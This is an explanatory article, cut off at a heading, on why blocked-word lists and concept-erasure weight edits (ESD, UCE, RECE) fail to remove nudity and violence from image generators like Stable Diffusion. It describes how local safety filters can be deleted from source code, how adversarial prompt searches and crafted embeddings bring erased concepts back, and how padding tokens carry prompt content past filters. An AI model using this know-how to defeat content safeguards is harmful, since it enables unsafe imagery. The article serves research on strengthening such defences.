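# Why harmful concepts in image generators are hard to remove by blocking words or editing a few weights

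## How an image generator turns words into pictures, and what removing a concept means

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Flux, makes a picture from a written description called a prompt. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, often taken from the web. Those collections contain nudity, violence and other material that the trained models can reproduce, even though the developers would rather they didn't. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran one fixed set of mostly provocative prompts through 17 downloadable models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year.

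Researchers use the word "concept" for anything recognisable that a model can depict, such as an object, a painter's style, a person, nudity or violence. Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. Two simple ways to try to stop a model from depicting a harmful concept are to refuse prompts that contain certain words and to edit a small part of the model. Both often fail, and one explanation is that many different inputs lead to the concept and many parts of the model carry information about it. Judging that explanation requires knowing roughly what the parts are.

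### One prompt, step by step

Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that much of the erasure research still uses, turns a prompt such as "a bear beside a lake" into a picture using three networks: a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

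Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds an end-of-text token. The text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes this encoder as having 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer, where token positions exchange information, and a small network that processes the result. Each position receives information only from earlier ones, so if "bear" comes before "lake" in the prompt, the vector for "lake" can carry information about "bear", but not the reverse. The end-of-text token comes last, so its vector can summarise the whole prompt. The encoder's output is the text embedding, a list with one vector for each token position.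 The denoiser receives the prompt only in this form, and two prompts with no word in common can produce similar embeddings.

The picture starts as random noise. To save computing, the model works on a latent, a compressed version of an image that the autoencoder can expand again. In training, the developers took the latents of real images, added a known amount of noise, and adjusted the denoiser until it predicted that noise well. The quantity they minimised was

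L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise actually added, z_t the noisy latent at step t, c the text embedding of the caption, and ε_θ the denoiser's prediction. Generation runs this backwards. The denoiser predicts the noise in a latent that is nothing but noise, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats, typically 50 times for this model. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the last latent into the finished picture in a single pass.

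The text gets into the picture through cross-attention. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent and enlarges it again, and *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) places its cross-attention layers at four resolutions, from 64 down to 8. Each of these layers computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Every location in the half-formed picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and every token position supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The layer computes the keys and values by multiplying the text embedding by two weight matrices, W_K and W_V. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the layer adds at that location. The length of the vectors, d, is used only to keep the numbers in range. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) draws these matches as maps over the image for single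 words, including "bear" and "bird". People who wanted to remove a concept understandably targeted W_K and W_V first, because all the text that cross-attention uses passes through them.

One more ingredient makes the picture follow the prompt closely. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty caption, and exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. In the form usual for text prompts, which *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) sets out, it reads

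ε̃(z_t, c) = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

with ∅ for the empty caption and s for the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans wrote (1 + w) times the prompted prediction minus w times the unprompted one, which is the same thing with s = 1 + w.) At s = 1 the formula returns the plain prompted prediction. Larger values give better individual pictures and less variety. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, use 7.5 when they test Stable Diffusion 1.4, a setting at which any difference the prompt makes counts seven and a half times over, at every step. The same arithmetic applies to a faint trace of a concept that an edit has left behind.

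Newer generators use different components. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) added a second text encoder and made the U-Net three times larger. The model that Friedrich and colleagues trained uses a text encoder from the T5 family and a transformer as its denoiser. Newer generators still turn noise into an image through repeated updates, as Zheng and colleagues stress, but erasure research has been slow to adopt the new designs. In September 2026, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues released a library for comparing twelve erasure techniques (*eval-unlearn*). It still runs eleven of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the other needs a close variant of that model.

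### Where a maker can intervene

A word list rejects prompts that contain a listed term before the generator processes them. This takes little computation but is imprecise. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between how toxic a prompt reads and whether the picture is unsafe. A filter can instead score the prompt's text embedding, which gives it some chance of catching paraphrases.

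A maker can also change the weights, the numbers that training has set inside the text encoder and the denoiser. One way is to fine-tune them, which means training the model a little further so that it loses the concept. Another is a closed-form edit, which uses a formula to calculate the weight change directly from a phrase such as "nudity" and a replacement for it. Closed-form edits are very fast, and Basu and colleagues report one that takes under a second.

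After the last step, an output filter can inspect the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with one that turns explicit images black. The earliest place to intervene is the training data. OpenAI removed every image containing people from the data for its GLIDE model, and Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that editing a finished model looks attractive because retraining a whole one is so expensive.

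Guidance can also steer each sampling step away from an unwanted concept if the program puts that concept where the empty caption normally goes. Users call this a negative prompt.

On a hosted service, the user sends a prompt and gets a picture back, and all the filters run on the company's computers. A user who downloads the model has a file of weights and some code that runs it, and the word list, the output filter and the negative prompt are just lines in that code. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that anyone can disable Stable Diffusion's detector by editing the source, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes the same point about external safety filters in general. The denoiser works the same without these filters. This matters because so much image generation happens on downloaded models. Zheng and colleagues cite records of 40.6 million images posted on Civitai, a site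 for sharing such models and their output. The share of those images flagged as unsafe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

An edit to the weights, by contrast, is part of the file people download. It is a barrier to people who only type prompts into the model, but much less of a barrier to people who train it further, since further training can in principle bring an erased concept back. Zheng and colleagues leave such people out of their threat model for this reason.

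### What would count as removal

Suppose a maker erases "church" from a model, and the model then produces a picture of a barn for the prompt "a church on a hill". The picture tells us little about whether the concept is gone, because even an unedited model produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters, as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They distinguish avoidance, where the edit steers generation away from a concept the model could still depict, from destruction, where the edit makes the concept unlikely whatever the input. The ability that survives an avoidance edit is called residual knowledge. Real methods do not fit neatly into these two kinds, as Lu and colleagues note of several they tested.

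In the strictest sense, a concept has been removed when no input can produce it. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that checking this would mean trying every possible prompt and every possible starting noise, which nobody can do. Every success in this literature therefore covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The boundaries of a concept are also open to dispute. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and they have no settled answer.

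### Four claims inside one explanation

The explanation under examination bundles together four claims, each of which could be false while the others hold.

1. Many triggers lead to one concept, a trigger being any input that makes the model produce it. A short list of blocked phrases or embeddings that stopped the concept for every prompt, including prompts found by automated search, would count against this.
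2. Many components contribute to the concept. The contrary finding would be a small, fixed set of layers, neurons or weights whose ablation (switching them off, usually by setting them to zero) removes the concept for every input. A concept of that sort is localised; otherwise it is distributed.
3. The same components serve harmless concepts. If someone removed the harmful concept completely and harmless pictures stayed as they were, close relatives of the concept included, this claim would be in trouble.
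4. The model can rebuild the concept from harmless parts. Against this would count a model that had seen all the parts in training, but never the concept, and that failed to produce it under determined prompting.

The first claim is enough to show that word lists fail, however the model works inside. It doesn't rule out weight edits, because a thousand different prompts might all depend on one layer, and disabling that layer would stop them all from working. Basu and colleagues reported in 2023 that knowledge was spread across the U-Net, but that a single layer was decisive in the text encoder. The second and third claims explain why small weight edits are hard. Editing a few parts leaves others working, and editing all of them damages harmless pictures. The fourth is the most awkward problem because it would remain even after a perfect deletion. A generator can draw a bear playing chess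 without a single training image of one, and nothing limits this ability to harmless combinations.

A failed edit is also weaker evidence for the second claim than it looks, because the edit may have aimed at the wrong place or started from too narrow a phrase. Zheng and colleagues argue that most editing methods also never correct the model on the half-finished latents that the edited model itself produces while sampling, so the edit goes wrong there. If they are right, some failures result from how people train the edits and are only weak evidence about where the concept sits. Experiments that switch parts off directly provide better evidence.

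### How researchers keep score

For nudity the usual measure is a detector count. The researcher generates one image for each prompt in a fixed set and counts what an automatic detector flags. With NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) gives a count of 209 detections for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a standard set. The detector had to reach a confidence of 0.75. Chen and colleagues put the output of the same model on the same prompts before human annotators, who found nudity in 15.5% of the images, or roughly 730. The two figures count different things (body parts above a threshold, pictures that people judged to contain nudity), yet a gap of more than threefold is a good reason to distrust any single count. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) handles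 this sensibly by reporting results at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8. Comparisons before and after an edit usually take the form

erasure proportion = (N_before − N_after) / N_before

where N is the number of flagged images.

For objects, researchers measure classifier accuracy, the share of images in which an image classifier recognises the requested object. After a good erasure, this share should be near zero for the erased object and unchanged for everything else.

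The CLIP score measures how similar an image and a text are when CLIP turns both into vectors. A low score against the name of the erased concept suggests that the erasure worked, and a high score against harmless prompts suggests that the model still follows instructions. The scores fall in a narrow range. In tests by Lu and colleagues, images from the unedited model score about 30 against the concept's name, and images from edited models given plain prompts still score between 20 and 24. The score can also rank methods misleadingly. One method left the target recognisable to the classifier in only 0.6% of images but scored 24.3, which is worse than the 22.4 scored by a method that left it recognisable in 4.4%. Ren and colleagues add a version of the score for prompts that mix the erased concept with other content. With Mickey Mouse erased, for example, "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger"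 should still produce somebody eating a burger.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the distribution of a large batch of generated images is from that of a large batch of real ones, so lower is better. Friedrich and colleagues compute it on 30,000 images per model. FID detects a general loss of quality, but an average over thousands of pictures can hide damage to one concept. Creţu and colleagues saw hardly any significant change in a related measure after they filtered images of children out of training data, although one of their filtered models had become worse at drawing playgrounds.

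Both kinds of measure are needed together because a broken generator passes any test of erasure. Zheng and colleagues report that one fine-tuning method cut the unsafe rate of Z-Image, a recent generator, from 12.2% to 1.3%, the lowest in their comparison. But Z-Image's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts, fell from 61 to 14. Such losses of quality or of harmless concepts are called collateral damage.

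The recovery rate is the share of attempts in which an erased concept reappears under a stated test. Even a low rate offers limited protection, because each image takes seconds to generate and an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Creţu and colleagues use this formula to convert recovery rates into numbers of queries. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 299 attempts at r = 1% and 29 at r = 10%.

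Rates from different papers can seldom be compared directly, because published techniques come with different datasets, measures and settings. Mansi and colleagues built their library for this reason. It groups nine measures into four families: erasure, resistance to adversarial prompts, image quality, and retention of other concepts.

### Churches in place of harm

Much of what researchers know about erasing harmful concepts comes from erasing harmless ones, such as churches, golf balls and Van Gogh's style. Lu and colleagues tested ten objects and three painters, and only three of the 33 concepts in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) are harmful. Researchers often use harmless concepts because the images are safe to look at and publish, and because standard classifiers recognise a church reliably, whereas people disagree about what counts as disturbing. Creţu and colleagues studied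 defences against child sexual abuse material, which they could not lawfully generate, so they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a proxy. They hypothesised that the proxy shares the compositional character of the real target, but they say they cannot confirm this.

The substitution has a drawback. Ren and colleagues separated general concepts (harm and nudity) from specific ones such as celebrities, objects and art styles, and found that the same methods perform differently on the two groups. Prompts for a specific concept name it outright, while prompts for harm or nudity tend to be varied and indirect. Results can also differ between two harmful concepts. In Zheng and colleagues' figures, one closed-form edit of Stable Diffusion 1.4 cut the share of flagged images by 70% on sexual prompts (from 54.5% to 16.2%), but by only 42% on violent ones (from 40.1% to 23.3%). Lu and colleagues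 leave violence out of their study, along with verbs, relationships and other abstract ideas.

For the claim about triggers, tests on churches probably understate how hard it is to remove a harmful concept such as violence. A church has a common name and a fairly fixed look, so an edit that fails on churches will probably fail on violence too, and success on churches doesn't show that an edit would work on violence. For the claim about components, the direction of the error is much harder to predict. A concept with no fixed look might occupy more of the model than a church does, or it might depend on a few parts that churches never use. Only experiments on the harmful concept itself can show which is true.

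## Theory: what an edit built from one phrase changes

An erasure usually starts from a phrase, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh", because a phrase is the easiest way to specify a concept. Much of the later work builds on two methods from 2023. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the denoiser, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) computes new cross-attention weights with a formula. For a single phrase, the formula can be solved in a few lines of algebra, and the solution shows exactly how far the edit reaches beyond that phrase.

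### Training the denoiser away from a phrase

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, designed ESD to make an image less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with a phrase c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here η sets the strength. As a training target for the noise prediction, this becomes

ε_new(z_t, c) ← ε_old(z_t, ∅) − η · [ε_old(z_t, c) − ε_old(z_t, ∅)]

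The term in brackets is the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but here it is subtracted. Training uses two versions of the model, the frozen original and a copy that is updated. The copy generates a partly denoised latent from the phrase, and the original predicts the noise in that latent with and without the phrase. Each training step then moves the copy's prediction towards the right-hand side of the formula. After 1,000 steps, the phrase pushes the image away from the concept it used to produce. If the copy matched the formula exactly and its prediction without a prompt had not changed, a guidance scale of 7.5 with η = 1 would act like a scale of −7.5 in the original model.

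Raising η erases slightly more of the concept but does much more damage to other images. With η = 1, ESD removed 83% of nudity detections and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 10, it removed 92% of detections and reduced accuracy by 34%.

How much an edit changes also depends on which weights are trained. The ESD-x version trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net. ESD-x removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and leaves other painters' styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u also removes traces of Van Gogh from other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues chose ESD-u for removing nudity, because prompts that lead to nude images often don't mention nudity.

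Only the erased phrase, c, appears in the training target. The edit affects other prompts through shared weights, and those effects have to be measured. In one test, researchers used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", each in a separate model, and then prompted each model with the tower's name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. The researchers conclude that ESD responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to particular words. That seems fair, but the edited models still drew the tower about half as often as the original, which would be a poor result for a harmful concept.

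### Solving for the weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skip the training. UCE takes a list of phrases to erase and a list to keep, and looks for a new matrix W′ to replace W, which stands for W_K or W_V in a cross-attention layer. It minimises

Σ_erase |W′c_i − v_i|² + Σ_keep |W′c_j − Wc_j|²

Each target v_i is the output that the old weights give for a replacement phrase, such as "art" for a painter's name or the empty prompt for "nudity". The solution requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible if the listed phrases span too few directions. UCE therefore adds a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the old weights in any direction. With nothing on the keep list, UCE is the same as an older method called TIME. Basu and colleagues' sub-second edit, DIFF-QUICKFIX, and a later method, LOCOEDIT, also use closed-form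 solutions but choose their layers differently.

Now take one phrase with vector k, one target v and an empty keep list. The quantity to minimise is

|W′k − v|² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

where the last term adds up the squared changes to all the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(W′k − v)kᵀ + λ(W′ − W) = 0

and, with D = W′ − W for the change,

D(kkᵀ + λI) = (v − Wk)kᵀ

Multiplying kᵀ by (kkᵀ + λI) just returns kᵀ scaled by λ + |k|², so D must be (v − Wk)kᵀ / (λ + |k|²). For any input vector x, the new output is therefore

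W′x = Wx + (v − Wk) · (k·x) / (λ + |k|²)

The displacement v − Wk is the same for every input. The input affects only how much of it the layer adds, and it does so only through k·x, its overlap with the erased phrase. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 the text vectors have 768 components, which leaves 767 independent directions that the edit doesn't touch at all. (λ = 0 is a limiting case here, since UCE needs some pull to make the matrix invertible.)

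Fine-tuning the same matrices on one phrase has a similar limit. In plain gradient descent, each step changes W by a sum of terms g_j k_jᵀ, with one term for each token vector k_j in the phrase. W's output for an input at right angles to all those vectors does not change, however long the training lasts. This holds only loosely for ESD-x, because ESD uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately.

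### A church, a chapel and a castle

Suppose a maker erases "church", all vectors have length 1, and "chapel" overlaps "church" by 0.6 (the overlaps here are invented). With λ = 0, "church" moves all the way to its replacement, "chapel" moves by 60% of that displacement, and a phrase at right angles to "church" doesn't move. With λ = 0.25, "church" moves by only 1/1.25 = 80% of the full displacement, and "chapel" by 0.6/1.25 = 48%.

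The vector for "chapel" is 0.6k + 0.8u, where u is a direction at right angles to k. When λ = 0, the edited layer turns this vector into 0.6v + 0.8Wu, so how much of the church survives in "chapel" depends on what Wu contains. If u has nothing to do with churches, the erasure works on "chapel" as well, but if u also leads the generator to draw the same kind of building, the edit leaves that effect intact. The 0.6 coefficient therefore does not mean that 40% of the church survives.

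The maker would like to leave "castle" alone, but it overlaps "church" by 0.3, so the edit causes collateral damage, moving "castle" by 30% with λ = 0 and by 24% with λ = 0.25. A larger λ makes the edit gentler but no more selective, because "chapel" always moves exactly twice as far as "castle".

To make the edit cover "chapel", the maker can also erase the direction u. "Castle" overlaps the first erased direction by 0.3 and u by 0.4. Because the two directions are at right angles, erasing both redirects √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 of the vector for "castle". The table gives the share of each phrase's vector that the edit redirects.

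| Phrase | k erased, λ = 0 | k erased, λ = 0.25 | k and u erased, λ = 0 | k and u erased, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "church" | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| "chapel" | 60% | 48% | 100% | 80% |
| "castle" | 30% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| a phrase at right angles to both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Erasing another direction can never lower any of these shares, for paraphrases or for harmless phrases. For a vector that points in a random direction, erasing n of the 768 directions redirects n/768 of its squared length on average, or 13% for 100 directions and 65% for 500. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used UCE to erase painters from a list of 1,000 while protecting the rest. The FID on ordinary captions rose from 14.5 to 15.1 with 100 painters erased, and to 72.4 with 500. The comparison is only rough, because painters' names don't point in random directions.

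When concepts are erased one after another, each new edit can also shift the output for concepts erased earlier. If the maker erases "church" today and "chapel" next month, the second edit shifts the output for "church" again, by 60% of the new displacement if λ = 0. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) removed up to ten styles in sequence from newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. UCE's combined score for erasure and retention dropped sharply as the edits accumulated.

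### Protecting the neighbours

"Castle" can be protected by putting it on the keep list. If the edit must leave "castle" exactly where it was, D can use only the part of k at right angles to it. In the example, where "chapel" and "castle" overlap by 0.5, "church" still moves by the full displacement and "castle" doesn't move, while "chapel" moves by 49% of the displacement instead of 60%. But a phrase with no overlap with "church" and an overlap of 0.87 with "castle", which the original edit didn't move, now moves by 29% of the displacement in the opposite direction. If the keep list contains 768 independent phrases, any edit will move at least one of them.

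UCE's keep list is softer than this, because it trades errors on kept phrases against errors on erased ones. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this approach when one phrase is erased. If a kept phrase overlaps the erased one, after rescaling the overlap to account for everything on both lists, it must move by at least a corresponding fraction of the erased phrase's displacement. The paper's own method imposes the hard constraint instead. When ten kinds of object were erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, UCE left the target recognisable in 7.8% of images on average and lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by 6.7 points. With the hard constraint, the figures were 0.8% and 2.4 points.

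The trade-off is real, but much of the damage in published results comes from how a particular edit is calculated. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) rotate the whole matrix instead of adding to it, which preserves the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. After they erased 100 celebrities at once, a face recogniser still identified 3.4% of the targets, and its accuracy on 100 other celebrities fell from 97.5% to 94.4%. That is impressive for a single calculation, but the prompts gave the celebrities' names, so the test did not cover paraphrases.

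### RECE: find what still works, then erase that

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from the observation that UCE's edited model can still produce nude images. Their method, RECE, first applies UCE to a phrase with embedding c. It then looks for a new embedding c′ that makes the edited weights behave as the old ones did for c, by minimising

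Σ_layers |W′c′ − Wc|² + μ|c′|²

This too has a closed-form solution. RECE then uses another UCE edit to map c′ to the harmless replacement, and repeats the process. The μ term keeps the norm of c′ small. Gong and colleagues found that without this term, erasing the new embeddings badly damaged unrelated images.

For nudity, the researchers ran the loop for three rounds. Embeddings from those rounds still produced nude images, but embeddings from the next two did not, so the researchers stopped at three to limit damage to the rest of the model. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet's count fell from 646 in the original model to 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The procedure took 3.4 seconds and changed 2.23% of the U-Net's weights. With a longer list of unsafe terms, RECE also reduced the share of flagged images on violent prompts to 14.2%, well below UCE's.

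The extra coverage sometimes makes the model much worse at generating other things. UCE left garbage trucks recognisable in 14.8% of images. RECE reduced that to zero, but accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 78.7% to 65.4%. Erasing churches with RECE caused no such drop. Sun and colleagues tested both methods by erasing 10, 50 and then 100 celebrities. RECE left almost no target recognisable, but accuracy on other celebrities fell to 80%, 36% and 22% respectively. UCE kept that accuracy at 91%, 88% and 77%, but 2%, 39% and 59% of its targets stayed recognisable. Even with RECE's loop, two automated prompt searches that use the model's own weights brought nudity back in about 65% of cases, according to Gong and colleagues.

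It is tempting to treat the three rounds as a rough count of the directions that nudity occupies. The algebra doesn't support this. UCE's target for k is the old output for some replacement phrase k*, so the edited matrix is W′ = WM, where

M = I + (k* − k)kᵀ / (λ + |k|²)

The edit has the same effect as multiplying the text embedding by a matrix M and then applying the old weights. M depends only on the two phrases and λ, so it is the same in every edited layer. It also has an inverse, except when k·k* equals −λ. So some embedding makes every edited layer respond exactly as it did to "church" before the edit, even if churches occupied a single direction in the original model. With λ = 0 and a replacement that overlaps "church" by 0.5, this embedding is 2.65 times as long as the original. Perhaps no typed prompt produces such a vector, but the first success of RECE's search was close to guaranteed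 for any concept. Its later failures are partly due to the μ term, which steers the search away from long vectors.

The need for repetition does show that a UCE edit redirects a phrase and leaves residual knowledge behind. A side result in the same paper is better evidence that one phrase covers only part of a concept. Given only the prompt "nudity", Stable Diffusion 1.4 depicts women almost exclusively. After UCE erased that word, detections of female nudity on I2P fell by 82%, while detections of male nudity fell by only 52%. The counts are small (56 male detections before the edit), but we would expect this pattern if an edit affects other inputs more when they overlap more with the phrase.

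### Where the algebra stops

The formula describes one linear layer, but the network around it is nonlinear. A changed W_K affects the image through the softmax, where a small change in a key can move attention from one token to another. The output of a changed W_V passes through dozens more layers over many denoising steps. So an output that has moved 60% of the way to "building" could produce a plain building, an ordinary church or something in between. The formula also covers only the information that enters through the text. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it, and found that the U-Net's self-attention layers contributed to the car's features in both.

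The vector x also varies more than the example suggests. It depends on the earlier words and the token's position, so "castle" has a different vector in every prompt. Zhang and colleagues think this is why their method loses 2.4 points of accuracy on phrases that, according to their theorem, it should leave completely unchanged. The loss was 0.6 points when they edited the embedding layers of Flux, where position has no effect. UCE, applied to the same layers, still left churches recognisable in 63% of images and golf balls in 76%.

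The formula also doesn't determine how many directions a real concept occupies. In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) search the text encoder's vocabulary for tokens that steer the denoiser much as the target does. They erase the span of all these tokens, minus anything it shares with the concepts they want to keep. They then look for triggers that still work, and add a direction for a new trigger only if the part of it outside both the erased and the protected directions exceeds a threshold they set. The number of directions they end up with therefore depends on that threshold, how hard they searched and what they chose to protect, as well as on the concept.

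## Words and tokens: evidence from real prompts and prompt experiments

Nobody can work out from the algebra how many different prompts lead to a harmful concept in practice, so it helps to look at what people have typed. Most studies of nudity erasure use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of prompts that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023).

### What people type

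Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a searchable website of Stable Diffusion prompts and the resulting images, using search terms for seven kinds of content, including violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate. Perspective, a classifier that scores how toxic a text is, rated only about 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. Yet automatic detectors classified about 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion made from the prompts as inappropriate. Even if every prompt rated toxic had produced only inappropriate images, a filter that rejected those prompts would have prevented less than 4% of the inappropriate images.

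This is weaker evidence against word lists than it looks. Perspective is a tool for online comments, and a list for an image generator would include many words that aren't insulting. The 39% figure also isn't a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers searched for prompts linked to unsafe pictures. But the set does show that a prompt nobody designed to get past a filter can read as fairly harmless and still lead to an unsafe picture.

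Companies that blocked words have rejected legitimate prompts and still let harmful images through. In February 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that Midjourney was rejecting prompts that contained various anatomical terms for the human reproductive system. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, described the ban as a stopgap against shocking or gory images, but it also blocked people who wanted medical illustrations. In March 2024, Microsoft blocked several terms in its image generator, Copilot Designer, after one of its engineers, Shane Jones, complained about violent and sexual output. CNBC found that an ordinary prompt about a traffic accident still produced gore. *PurifyGen* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) still describes text blacklists as easy to get round.

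### The end of the prompt

When a word list rejects a prompt, the generator receives none of it, but a defence that acts on the text embedding does so only after the encoder has copied some of each word's meaning into other token positions.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 always gives its denoiser 77 vectors. For the prompt "a blue bird", one vector is for a start marker, three are for the words, and the other 73 are for copies of the end-of-text token, which fill the unused space. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) swapped the end-of-text vectors between pairs of prompts and left the word vectors unchanged. When they combined the word vectors of "a brown chair" with the end-of-text vectors of "a blue bird", the model drew a bird with some of the chair's brown.

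The researchers then used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check how well each hybrid image matched the two original prompts. The average score was 0.44 for the prompt that supplied the end-of-text vectors and 0.33 for the prompt that supplied the words, so the end-of-text vectors had more influence on the image, but the words still had some. Images from ordinary prompts score 0.90 on this test, so the hybrids matched neither prompt well.

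A second experiment shows the redundancy more directly. When Yi and colleagues replaced all the words' vectors with zeros and kept the end-of-text vectors, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.75. When they zeroed the end-of-text vectors instead, it fell to 0.54. Random noise in place of zeros gave 0.77 and 0.36, respectively. Much of the prompt's content survives without the words' vectors, and a good deal survives without the end-of-text vectors, so a defence that deletes one forbidden word's vector after the encoder has finished removes very little.

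End-of-text tokens influence the image more than the prompt's words for two reasons. In CLIP's one-way encoder, they can draw on the whole prompt, which most words can't. They also far outnumber the words in a short prompt. To test the second reason, Yi and colleagues repeated the prompt's words, leaving room for fewer end-of-text tokens. As the number of these tokens fell, the images followed the words more closely. The first few end-of-text tokens also mattered more than the later ones.

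Even one token's vector can carry most of a prompt's meaning. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) tested this in SDXL-Turbo, a fast generator that uses CLIP, by keeping the end-of-text vector and replacing all the others with vectors from an empty prompt. The image matched the prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% with all the original vectors. *STEDiff* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect for the prompt "a man riding a bicycle", though only as an example.

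Yi and colleagues also tested whether the end-of-text vectors influence the picture mainly through the keys in cross-attention, which direct attention, or through the values, which supply content. When they exchanged only the end-of-text keys, the images still followed the words (0.71 against 0.24). When they exchanged only the values, the images followed the other prompt slightly more (0.40 against 0.37). The start marker receives more than 90% of the attention, so changing the remaining keys can have little effect. This suggests that W_V, the matrix that produces the values, is the more important one to edit to change what the end-of-text tokens contribute.

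The prompt has most of its effect early in generation, while the rough shapes form. When Yi and colleagues dropped the prompt for the last 30 of 50 denoising steps, the average CLIP score fell only from 31.0 to 30.5. A filter that cleans the text embedding halfway through generation therefore acts too late to prevent most of the prompt's effect.

### Padding in other models

Other generators fill the unused positions with a dedicated padding token. Padding has no meaning of its own, but a model can learn to store information in those positions. In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) tested whether six generators do this. They encoded a prompt, then replaced the words' vectors with vectors from a prompt containing only padding, so any trace of the original prompt in the image had to come from the padding positions. They also tested the reverse, keeping the words' vectors and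 replacing the padding's. They used 500 prompts and made ten images from each.

The models fell into three groups. In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, the padding carried almost nothing. The developers of these models had kept the text encoder frozen while they trained the denoiser, so the encoder never had a reason to put anything useful there. (The end-of-text token is a separate matter. On its own it scored 31 on CLIP similarity in Stable Diffusion 2, against 33 for the full embedding.)

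In the second group, the developers had trained the text encoder to produce images, and the padding did carry meaning. The clearest case is a generator that combines LLaMA, a language model, with a U-Net. Toker and colleagues measured how far each set of images was from the images made with the full embedding, using a distance similar to FID. Images made from the padding alone were much closer, at 0.48, than images made from the words alone, at 7.37. Most of the information was in the padding positions nearest the words.

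Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 make up the third group. Their text encoders are frozen, and the padding holds almost no information when it leaves the encoder. But their denoisers update the text vectors along with the image, so information can flow into the padding during generation. To detect this, Toker and colleagues replaced the words' vectors before every attention layer at every step. With only the padding left, Flux's images had a CLIP similarity of 22 to the prompt, compared with 33 for the full prompt and 10 for padding that had never been exposed to the prompt. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding alone produced a scene that was cosy but didn't otherwise match the prompt. The padding seems to hold visual character more than subject matter.

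A filter that cleans the words' vectors would therefore work differently in each group. In the LLaMA model, it would miss the positions that matter most. In Flux, the padding would start clean, but any harmful content the filter left in the words could spread into it later.

### One token or many

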